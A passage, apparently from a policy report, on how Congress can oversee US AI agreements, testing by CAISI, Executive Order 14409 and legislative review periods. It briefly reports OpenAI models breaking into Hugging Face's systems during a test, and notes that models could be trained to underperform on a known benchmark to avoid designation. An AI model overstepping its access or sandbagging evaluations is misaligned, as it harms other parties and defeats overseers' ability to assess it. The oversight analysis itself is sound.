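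Most of the causes of late reporting were mundane. Signed originals arrived late from foreign partners, staff left, officials argued about whether an instrument qualified or could be made public, and the State Department made mistakes. The department cannot easily tell which agencies are slow, because its database does not record who concluded an agreement or when they submitted it. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, remembers using the same database more than twenty years ago. The department planned to open an online portal in 2026, but it will be only for binding agreements and will not track lateness either.

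The State Department's website has the texts of non-binding instruments on one page and the legal authorities on another, in files arranged by month, with no way to search across them. In April 2026 there were 54 files. Someone looking for an AI memorandum without knowing when it was published would have to open the files one by one and then match the text to its authority by reference number.

GAO recommended that the department:

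1. track when agencies submit their texts;
2. assess the delays periodically and act on them;
3. ask for legal authority on the form for non-binding instruments;
4. give its staff a way to report suspected breaches of the Act;
5. ask agencies to confirm periodically that they have submitted everything or have nothing to submit;
6. write down its procedures for publishing on time;
7. make the website easier to search.

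The law already required the fourth of these. The 2022 amendment gave the department 270 days to create a reporting channel, but it had not done so by May 2026.

The State Department accepted five recommendations but rejected those on publication procedures and on having agencies confirm their compliance. It said its publication procedures were already adequate. GAO replied that the department had updated its regulation but had not written instructions for the staff who do the work. The department also thought it unreasonable to make agencies "attest" to their compliance, because it considered that the word carried legal implications. GAO changed the word to "confirm" and suggested asking once a year. According to Hollis, the department also objected that nobody had asked for anything similar with its 500 other mandatory reports. Hollis thinks the department's record justifies the unusual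 request, since officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get little credit for reporting them.

The refusal to ask for confirmation is the more serious of the two for AI, because when an agency reports nothing, it is still hard to tell why. A yearly confirmation would make someone at Commerce check, but it would not catch a testing memorandum that an official had mistakenly judged insignificant. Congress could address that by requiring agencies to list the non-binding instruments they decided not to report, with a line of explanation for each, although a list of every routine memorandum might be too long to read.

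### The standard statement of legal authority

The Act requires a detailed description of the legal authority for every item, including the specific section of any statute or constitutional provision. An agency that relies on Article II of the Constitution must explain why. For binding agreements, the State Department generally names a source of authority. For example, it cited provisions of atomic energy law for some Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreements.

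The department uses one standard paragraph to explain the authority for non-binding instruments. The department writes that this authority "derives from the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution", that the president may communicate with foreign governments and choose the form that diplomacy takes, and that agencies exercise those powers day to day under the president's supervision. It used this paragraph for the political understanding on military AI, memoranda with Poland and Romania on foreign disinformation, and the June 2026 memorandum with Iran.

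GAO objected mainly that the State Department had never asked the responsible agencies for their view of the legal authority behind each non-binding instrument. The Act calls for that view, and the regulation directs agencies to provide it, but the department's monthly request left the question out. GAO found that the department had no assurance that Article II was the only authority involved, though it did not conclude that citing Article II was wrong.

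The paragraph is a reasonable approach when an instrument is non-binding and no agency has to act under it. Such an instrument creates no legal obligation, so the president may need no statute to make one, and Congress would learn little from a long explanation of each. The case for the paragraph is weaker when an agency does have to act. CAISI's authority to test models, spend money and share results abroad depends on more than the president's power to hold talks. If Congress knew which statutes CAISI was relying on, it could decide whether to narrow them.

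In a second standard sentence, the department tells Congress that the government expects to need no new law or regulation to carry out an instrument. The department used this sentence for every item in the audit, binding or not. For the US-China incident channel, a statement about the need for new law would be the most useful part of the report, because the channel may not work well unless a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents. If the department reported the channel to Congress with the usual sentence, a committee should ask how the department expected to learn of an incident at a private laboratory.

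The State Department agreed to change the form, but the change had not affected the published record when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in September 2026. The statements then covered instruments up to July, only a month after the audit.

### The Lawfare lawsuit

The audit covered only two months of President Trump's second term. The Lawfare Institute, a non-profit publisher on national security law, sued the State Department on 6 March 2026 over what happened next (Wilczynski, 2026). The suit, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, seeks a court order requiring the department to publish all overdue texts and to meet its deadlines in future.

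In *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*, Anderson (2026) says the department posted nothing in the first months of 2025, published some texts by July, then stopped as it laid off staff and later resumed only sporadically. When Lawfare filed its complaint, the website had no text of any binding agreement that had entered into force since June 2025. Anderson is Lawfare's general counsel, so this is one side's version, but it includes specific claims that can be checked against archived copies of the website. Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, blames a lack of support from the department's political leaders and does not accuse its career staff of bad faith.

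The department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Lawfare lacked standing, meaning a personal injury serious enough to bring a claim in federal court. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected most of the department's arguments in an opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). The department had argued that Lawfare needed to show harm beyond being denied information that a statute requires the government to publish. Boasberg held that the denial was injury enough because the Case Act is "a quintessential public-disclosure law". He added that Lawfare had shown further harm anyway, since its writers had to spend more time on poorer sources.

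The department also suggested that other agencies might have failed to hand over the texts. Boasberg answered that the Act makes the State Department alone responsible for publication, with no exception for when other agencies do not cooperate. Staff cuts did not excuse missed deadlines either.

Boasberg dismissed Lawfare's claim that the department had adopted a general policy of ignoring the Act, because the complaint offered too little evidence of such a policy. He also dismissed a request for mandamus, an older kind of court order to officials, because ordinary administrative law already offered a remedy. He allowed the claims about specific agreements named in the complaint, including agreements on deportation and on Ukraine's minerals, to go ahead, but did not decide whether the department broke the law.

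The ruling is useful to someone trying to obtain an AI agreement, but it is narrow. A plaintiff would probably have to name the agreement and give reason to believe that it took effect more than 120 days earlier and that no exemption applies. Lawfare could do this because news reports had described the agreements it wanted. The case also concerns the public website, not the monthly reports to Congress. Members of the Commerce and Science committees could still benefit, because they do not receive those reports but can read whatever the department has to publish.

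Other judges may disagree about standing. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts require proof of further harm, and that courts have often refused to hear challenges to the executive's conduct of foreign policy. The State Department can also cite its own regulation, under which a failure to comply gives nobody a right to sue. That probably doesn't help much, because Lawfare relies on the deadline in the statute.

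On 8 September, as the case moved towards a decision on whether the department had complied, Anderson asked Lawfare's readers to send examples of other unpublished agreements. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described the case as pending. By then the department had published legal-authority statements for every month up to July 2026, so it had resumed some of the work. It is unclear whether those monthly files are complete.

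### Oral understandings

The Act requires binding oral agreements to be put in writing. If a question arises about whether an oral arrangement is binding, the regulation also requires the agency to write it down before State Department lawyers decide. The department told GAO that US agencies do not make oral international agreements, and it reported none during the audit period.

Neither text explicitly covers non-binding oral understandings, and the Congressional Research Service sets out two readings of the Act. The definition of a qualifying non-binding instrument could arguably include an oral one. But Supreme Court decisions suggest that when Congress imposes a requirement on one category but not another, judges may treat the omission as deliberate. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act.

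Until it does, a committee leader who wants the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting can either send the usual letter or ask the State Department whether the two presidents meant to be legally bound. The administration could reply to the letter that it has no text to provide. The State Department would almost certainly answer no, but officials might first have to write down what Trump and Xi had agreed.

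## How to oversee government testing agreements with AI developers

The Case Act gives Congress no right to see CAISI's agreements with American AI developers, because the developers are not foreign. A committee that wants the text or the test results has to use its general powers to question officials and demand documents. The majority party controls most of those powers. In 2026, most letters to the administration about AI testing came from Democrats, who were in the minority in both houses.

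### What CAISI's agreements provide

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the institute that became CAISI access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

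On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down by company or list any changes that developers made as a result, so the figure shows little more than how much testing CAISI did.

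Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could help if someone got around its safeguards. Reducing or removing the safeguards lets testers measure that ability directly. It also makes the test copy more dangerous than the finished product if someone steals it, so a committee has good reason to ask about security as well as results.

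Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. An agency such as the NSA could therefore learn a good deal about a commercial model through an agreement that only the Commerce Department signed.

NIST's announcement mentions the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but no statute. It summarises the agreements without reproducing them. The legal basis affects what CAISI can disclose. Federal laboratories often work with companies through cooperative research and development agreements. If CAISI used that form, federal law would forbid it to release a company's trade secrets and would let it withhold some joint results for up to five years. A looser memorandum would not provide those protections, although a federal employee who disclosed a trade secret without legal authority could still face criminal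 charges. A committee should find out which form CAISI used before accepting a claim that the law prevents disclosure.

The Commerce Department took the announcement down within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Committee staff should save copies of such announcements when they first appear.

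### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing frontier models. The Commerce Department is only one of the bodies they consult. The process has four steps:

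1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold. If so, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
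4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as coming before public release. The public may therefore get the model later still. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence.

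The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the second step because the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Congress could then question someone besides the NSA. But the centres' independence would be limited because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

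The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which sets out how developers take part. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and submitted edits. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

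That remark could help a committee because it suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified. Officials would then need another reason to withhold that part from Congress. Commercial confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold the general rules, since three competitors have commented on the same draft.

The framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had voluntarily disclosed that the company submitted its Astra model. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 6 October.

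The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued in a coalition letter that secrecy also distorts competition. If only the largest companies know the rules, smaller developers and those that release their models openly cannot prepare for a review. This is a practical reason to publish the procedure even if the benchmark stays classified.

In late September AI companies also signed a White House accord on voluntary safety principles, which Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

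### Who controls CAISI's findings?

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, the Wall Street Journal reported. CAISI still published a joint assessment with UK AISI in July, which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in early November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

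CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has been filling in.

On 12 October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Four weeks later, AP cited two unnamed former government officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether this was a milder form of the same plan.

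Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, so the second argument has some merit.

The informality of the arrangement makes it harder for Congress to oversee. A formal transfer would produce a written order and a named supervisor whom a committee could call to testify. Under an informal arrangement, a White House aide could ask testers to soften a finding without the Commerce Secretary knowing. Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so committees still have some access to them. But presidents often claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications confidential, and the claim is easier to make for advice inside the White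 House than for an agency's laboratory results. A committee worried about interference should ask for the draft and final versions of an assessment and the names of everyone outside CAISI who commented on it.

### What legislators asked for in 2026

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open findings help American developers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Apart from the Kimi K3 assessment, there is little sign that he got what he wanted.

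The most detailed request came on 3 August, when five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to six senior officials (Sen. Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked nine questions and wanted unclassified answers within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Several questions concerned government limits on access to particular models. On the testing process, the senators asked which agency decides and under what legal authority, whether outside experts can help, and how a company can contest a finding.

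Other legislators would do well to ask, as the senators did, what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to modify a model, and how they record the request. A voluntary test can become more like regulation if an official suggests a change and hints at export controls for a company that refuses. Without a record, Congress would have trouble finding out that this had happened.

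The senators' deadline passed in early September. Officials may have replied privately, but the framework was still secret a month later, so the senators had not received the public standards they asked for.

On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had lost two directors, removed documents and stopped publishing reports. The questions were good, but in the first Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted both directors, although he had said earlier in the letter that one of them, Fall, resigned. An agency that doesn't want to answer can use an avoidable error like this to correct the premise instead.

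Senators sent two letters in October. In the first, two Democrats asked what influence the industry had had on the framework, Gold reported. The second, to Clayton and Kratsios, came from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wanted CAISI to have enough money and expertise, and called for independent testing capacity at CAISI and the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The following month, AP reported that CAISI had no new permanent director and the same small budget, though four weeks is too short a time to judge the effect of a request for money.

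The Cantwell-Rounds letter is also a useful model because no single committee oversees the whole process, and two committees that ask the same questions together are harder to put off. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee are responsible for CAISI, the armed services and intelligence committees for the NSA, and the homeland security committees for CISA. An official can answer one committee truthfully and leave out whatever another committee oversees.

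### From a letter to a subpoena

**A member's letter** is the weakest tool, but anyone in Congress can use it. The Justice Department advised in 2017 that agencies can choose whether to answer requests for information from individual members, including ranking members. A letter works mainly through publicity and the member's other leverage, such as a senator's ability to delay a nomination until an answer arrives.

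**A committee request** normally comes from the chair, who can follow it with a hearing or a subpoena. It also has a legal advantage over a request from an individual member. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep trade secrets from the public but does not authorise them to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department reads the rule on Congress as covering committees and their chairs, not members acting alone. CAISI could therefore refuse a document to a ranking member more easily than to the chair.

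The minority can't schedule a hearing. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, had to ask its chair to call Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In August, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of AI companies, in a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). House Science Committee Democrats (2026) openly acknowledged in a letter to Kratsios about a research programme that, as the minority, they could not compel him to testify, and asked for a briefing instead. If the majority does hold a hearing, the rules of both houses generally let the minority demand a day for its own witnesses, but it cannot force them to come.

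Under a 1928 law, any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can request information from an executive agency on matters within their committee's jurisdiction, and the agency "shall" provide it. This gives the minority an unusual power to request information without the majority's support. Courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce the law. An appeals court let House Democrats sue in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after they dropped the case. Five members of the Senate committee could still use the law to ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's agreements, and officials would at least have to explain a refusal.

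**A closed briefing** can give a committee more information than a public hearing, because officials can discuss classified tests and unreleased models. The intelligence committees have the strongest claim to one because the law requires the executive to keep them informed of intelligence activities. Officials might dispute whether testing a commercial model is such an activity. The briefers also choose what to present, and members may leave knowing something important that they cannot repeat. Before accepting a briefing, a committee should ask to read the framework itself and settle which points officials will confirm afterwards in an unclassified letter.

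**An audit** doesn't depend on what officials choose to present, because GAO's auditors can examine agency records and interview staff. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs, so an audit is probably the strongest tool that the minority can count on. GAO could check how many models CAISI tested, whether it kept them secure and whether anyone changed its conclusions. Auditing the NSA would be harder, because the president can block GAO from suing for records of foreign intelligence activities. Audits are also slow. The Case Act audit appeared almost 15 months after the end of the period it covered. By then, AI companies had replaced most of the models that CAISI would have been testing at the start.

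**A subpoena** is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A committee can issue one by majority vote, and many House committees let the chair do it alone. Several Senate committees require the ranking member's consent or a vote. Subpoenas are hard to enforce against the executive branch because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress, and lawsuits take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021.

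Congress may find it easier to get the agreements from the developers. Each developer has a copy of its own agreement with CAISI and cannot itself claim executive privilege. The administration could still intervene, as the Justice Department did in 1976 when a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had requested wiretaps. The department sued to stop AT&T from complying, and the appeals court pushed the department and the subcommittee to negotiate instead of choosing a winner. An AI company in such a dispute would also have good reason to prefer a compromise, since it needs to stay on reasonable terms with both Congress and the administration.

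A change of Senate majority in January 2027 gives Democrats the committee chairs, control of the hearing schedule and most of the subpoena power. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee until 2025 and could return, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted before the November elections. The committee oversees the Commerce Department, so as chair she could call Lutnick to explain CAISI's agreements instead of writing to him. She could also schedule a hearing for February, when the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due.

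Passing new laws would be much harder. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors into AI companies, but Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature. A subpoena would be more persuasive with Republican votes, and Budd's and Rounds's letters suggest that some may be available. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is also leading an inquiry into an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

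### Trade secrets and classified methods

Besides helping attackers, a leaked test report could reveal to a company's competitors what its unreleased model can do and when it will appear. A developer that expects leaks can stop sharing models or share only the safer versions, so giving Congress more access to the tests could make them less useful.

These arguments are stronger against publication than against disclosure to a committee. In the 1970s, federal appeals judges allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give companies' confidential data to congressional committees, presuming that the committees would handle it responsibly. Committees can reduce the risk by reading documents at the agency, limiting the number of staff who see them and leaving out technical details they rarely need, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards.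 Committees do need to know the terms on which the government got the model.

Classifying the benchmark is easier to justify than withholding the framework. If the test questions were known, developers could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a hostile government could learn which cyber abilities the NSA worries about most. Publishing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object creates neither problem.

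Officials can send the classified part in an annex, as the five senators suggested. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and a member with no cleared technical adviser may learn little from a cyber benchmark. The intelligence committees have many cleared staff. The two committees that oversee CAISI could borrow some or arrange clearances for their own, preferably before a dispute begins.

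The administration could also publish summary statistics for the public, including how many models it tested each year, how many it designated as covered frontier models, how long reviews took on average and how often developers fixed a problem before release. Because only five companies are known to have agreements, even totals can reveal confidential information. If only one company released a major model in a quarter, a quarterly count of one designation would probably identify that model. Publishing annual figures a few months after the year ends would reduce that risk while still letting the public see whether the system works.

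CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models show that it can report conclusions without giving away its methods. They are an imperfect precedent, though, because CAISI did not depend on the Chinese developers for early access. An American company that hands over an unreleased model could reasonably ask to remove trade secrets from the assessment before publication, as long as it cannot remove the conclusions.

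### Questions to ask about any testing agreement

1. What type of agreement is it, which statute authorises it, and can the committee read the full text with any side letters?
2. Which leading developers have not signed, and has any signatory released a major model without submitting it?
3. How long did testers have the model, and did they get a version with reduced safeguards?
4. Which other agencies or foreign institutes received the model or the results, and what may they use them for?
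5. Who can edit, delay or stop a report, and has anyone outside the testing body done so?
6. Did officials ask the developer to change the model, and where is the written record?
7. Who checked that the changes worked?
8. What happens to the government's copy after the test, and has there been a security breach?
9. Which results can the committee make public, and on what date?

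## How to make an agreement wait: advance notice, review periods and votes to block

Under the Case Act, officials may already have shared test results or spent money by the time Congress reads an agreement. A *review period* requires the executive to notify Congress and then wait a fixed time before acting, which gives members time to hold hearings, bargain over the terms or vote to stop the agreement.

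No federal law imposes such a wait on AI safety agreements. Congress has created review periods for arms sales, civil nuclear cooperation and nuclear agreements with Iran, but it has never blocked a deal by vote under any of them. Presidents have sometimes trimmed or withdrawn deals during a review, so a review period can be useful even if the vote to block fails.

### Why a vote to block needs the president or two-thirds of each house

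Congress once reserved the power to cancel many executive decisions by a resolution that never went to the president. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. In 1975 the House of Representatives, acting alone, passed a resolution to reverse that decision. The Court struck down the House's action because a resolution that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and the president must have the chance to veto it.

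The laws on arms sales and nuclear cooperation had let the two houses together block a deal without the president's signature. The Court's reasoning ruled that out too, and in the mid-1980s Congress replaced those provisions with *joint resolutions of disapproval*, which the president can veto. A president who has just negotiated an agreement will normally veto a resolution to block it.

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, two-thirds of each chamber. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore save an agreement, even if everyone else in Congress wants to stop it.

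The November 2026 elections made little difference to this. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Voting alone, they would be 11 votes short of two-thirds in the Senate and as many as 31 short in the House. They will also lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster, according to Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*. A filibuster could block any resolution whose underlying statute does not guarantee it a vote.

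Congress could instead provide that an agreement has no effect until both houses approve it. *Chadha* permits this because the approval is an ordinary law, which the president will want to sign. The president would then have to win a majority in each house. With full attendance, 218 representatives or 51 senators could reject the agreement, and leaders of either house could stop it by never scheduling a vote. But a useful agreement could also fail merely because Congress was busy.

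### Arms sales: 30 days and no successful vote

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the value of an arms sale determines whether Congress reviews it. For many years the threshold for major equipment was $14 million, or $25 million for NATO members and some other allies, according to the Arms Control Association. The executive must formally notify Congress 30 calendar days before it offers the weapons or licenses their export. Kerr (2024) notes in *Arms Sales* that the wait is only 15 days for NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. The review period continues during a recess, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), so a review that starts in early August can end before members return.

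Senators who want to block an arms sale can force a vote on taking their resolution out of committee after ten days, or after five if the buyer is a close ally. House members cannot, so the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee decides whether a resolution leaves committee.

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 disapproval resolutions introduced since 1974, of which 102 were joint resolutions. Kerr reported that none had blocked a sale as of August 2024. Both houses passed one joint resolution in 1986 and three in 2019, and the president vetoed all four. In 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override his veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds. Opponents still changed the sale, because Reagan had removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to get his 34 votes.

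Much of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department shows a planned sale to the chairs and ranking members of the foreign affairs committees and usually waits until it has dealt with their objections. Committee leaders held up a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey until January 2024, after the Turkish parliament had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. This informal review may well be Congress's most effective power over arms sales, but it depends on the executive's willingness to wait. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with arms sales to Israel while Gregory Meeks, the House committee's ranking member, was still objecting.

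The president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency. Trump did this in May 2019 for 22 arms deals worth about $8 billion, mostly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress responded by passing three resolutions, which he vetoed that year.

Congress has a second chance to stop an arms sale because weapons take time to build. It can pass a law blocking the sale at any point before delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2019), although the law would need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority. An agreement to share AI test results doesn't give Congress that time, and nobody can take back the knowledge once a foreign institute has read a report on how a model can attack computer networks.

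### Civil nuclear agreements: 90 days that can still run out

The United States must conclude a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors, critical reactor parts or fuel there. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains that section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires Congress to review each agreement. The review has two periods totaling 90 days of "continuous session". This count gives Congress more time than the one for arms sales because it pauses when either chamber adjourns for more than three days. It still includes weekends, and the chambers can keep it running through a recess by holding brief formal sessions.

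Trump sent the agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August 2026, but the 90-day review did not start until the Senate returned on 14 September, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The review was due to end on 13 December, 90 calendar days later, so the autumn recesses counted towards the 90 days.

Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a disapproval resolution on 15 October, which gave the Senate committee 45 days to consider it. The full Senate could not vote until after 29 November (Krakoff, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*), which left it two weeks to do so. Meeks had introduced a resolution in the House on the day the review period began, but the House has no fast-track procedure for such resolutions, so its Republican leaders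 could ignore it.

Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that Merkley accused the administration of timing the submission around the recesses to prevent votes. The timing hurt, but the senators also lost a month by introducing their resolution later than Meeks. If they had introduced it on the same day he did, the committee's 45 days would have ended in late October.

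On 3 December congressional aides expected a close Senate vote within days and doubted that Congress could override a veto, according to *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an AP report published by WPXI. Merkley had already said that the House could not vote in time. Even if both houses had passed the resolution on 8 December, Trump could have let the deadline pass without vetoing the resolution, because the Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide on a bill.

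The review gave Congress a separate safeguards agreement, an assessment of the proliferation risks and two confidential letters along with the agreement itself, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Senior officials also briefed members several times in November. Markey and Merkley asked for a written promise that Congress could review any transfer of uranium enrichment technology that followed the agreement's two-year study of the subject. The administration had not agreed, but the request is sensible when a vote to block is likely to fail.

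Earlier reviews had more effect. President Bush sent Congress an agreement with Russia in May 2008. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explained that Congress could let it take effect, disapprove it, or approve it with or without conditions. Bush withdrew the agreement that September after Russia's war with Georgia. In 1985 Congress approved an agreement with China on condition that the president first certify several points about it, report to Congress and wait another 30 days of continuous session. The agreement did not come into operation until March 1998. A president can accept a conditional approval more easily than a disapproval, because it still allows the agreement to go ahead.

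The Atomic Energy Act also contains the stricter rule. If the president exempts an agreement from the Act's usual requirements, it cannot take effect until Congress passes a law approving it. Congress relaxed some requirements for India in 2006 and applied the same rule to the Indian agreement. Two years later the House approved that agreement by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. An agreement can evidently win approval under this rule if the president is willing to work for it.

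### Nuclear agreements with Iran: freezing the benefits

Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in 2015, while President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. It is the closest model for AI memoranda because it covers any agreement related to that programme "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) describes the procedure:

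1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president sends Congress the text with all side agreements, the Secretary of State's assessment of whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and a certification that the terms meet American security goals.
2. For the next 30 calendar days, the president may not relax any sanctions that Congress has imposed by statute.
3. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the president cannot give Iran that relief under the agreement. If Congress does nothing, the president can go ahead to the extent that other laws allow.

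The Act suspends the president's power to waive statutory sanctions, without cancelling the agreement or forbidding the talks. Because Congress gave the president that power, suspending it largely avoids the argument over who controls diplomacy. Iran mainly wanted sanctions relief, so freezing that relief would have stopped most of the deal.

Congress had 60 days to review the agreement in 2015 because the Act set a longer period for agreements submitted that summer. By 2 September, 34 senators had announced their support for the agreement, enough to sustain a veto. Obama did not need to use his veto because the disapproval resolution never came to a final vote in the Senate. The Act does not guarantee such a vote, and on 10 September only 58 senators voted to end debate, short of the 60 required. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the agreement, but that vote had no legal effect.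 The agreement went ahead despite majority opposition in both houses.

The Act has no expiry date, but the Trump administration did not fully apply it to its own deal with Iran. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026, during the war that had begun in February. Two days earlier, senators from both parties had demanded a review (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he had not thought about sending Congress the text but liked the idea (Al-Monitor, 2026).

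The White House sent Congress the U.S.-Iran memorandum on 18 June. The Treasury suspended sanctions on Iranian oil on 22 June, although a 30-day freeze would have lasted until about 18 July. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argued in FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that this appeared to violate the Act. Kittrie and Duncan Hollis, who had disagreed about Iran policy, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that Congress had also not received the assessment, the certification or the side agreements. Vice President Vance had mentioned "gentlemen's agreements", some of them oral.

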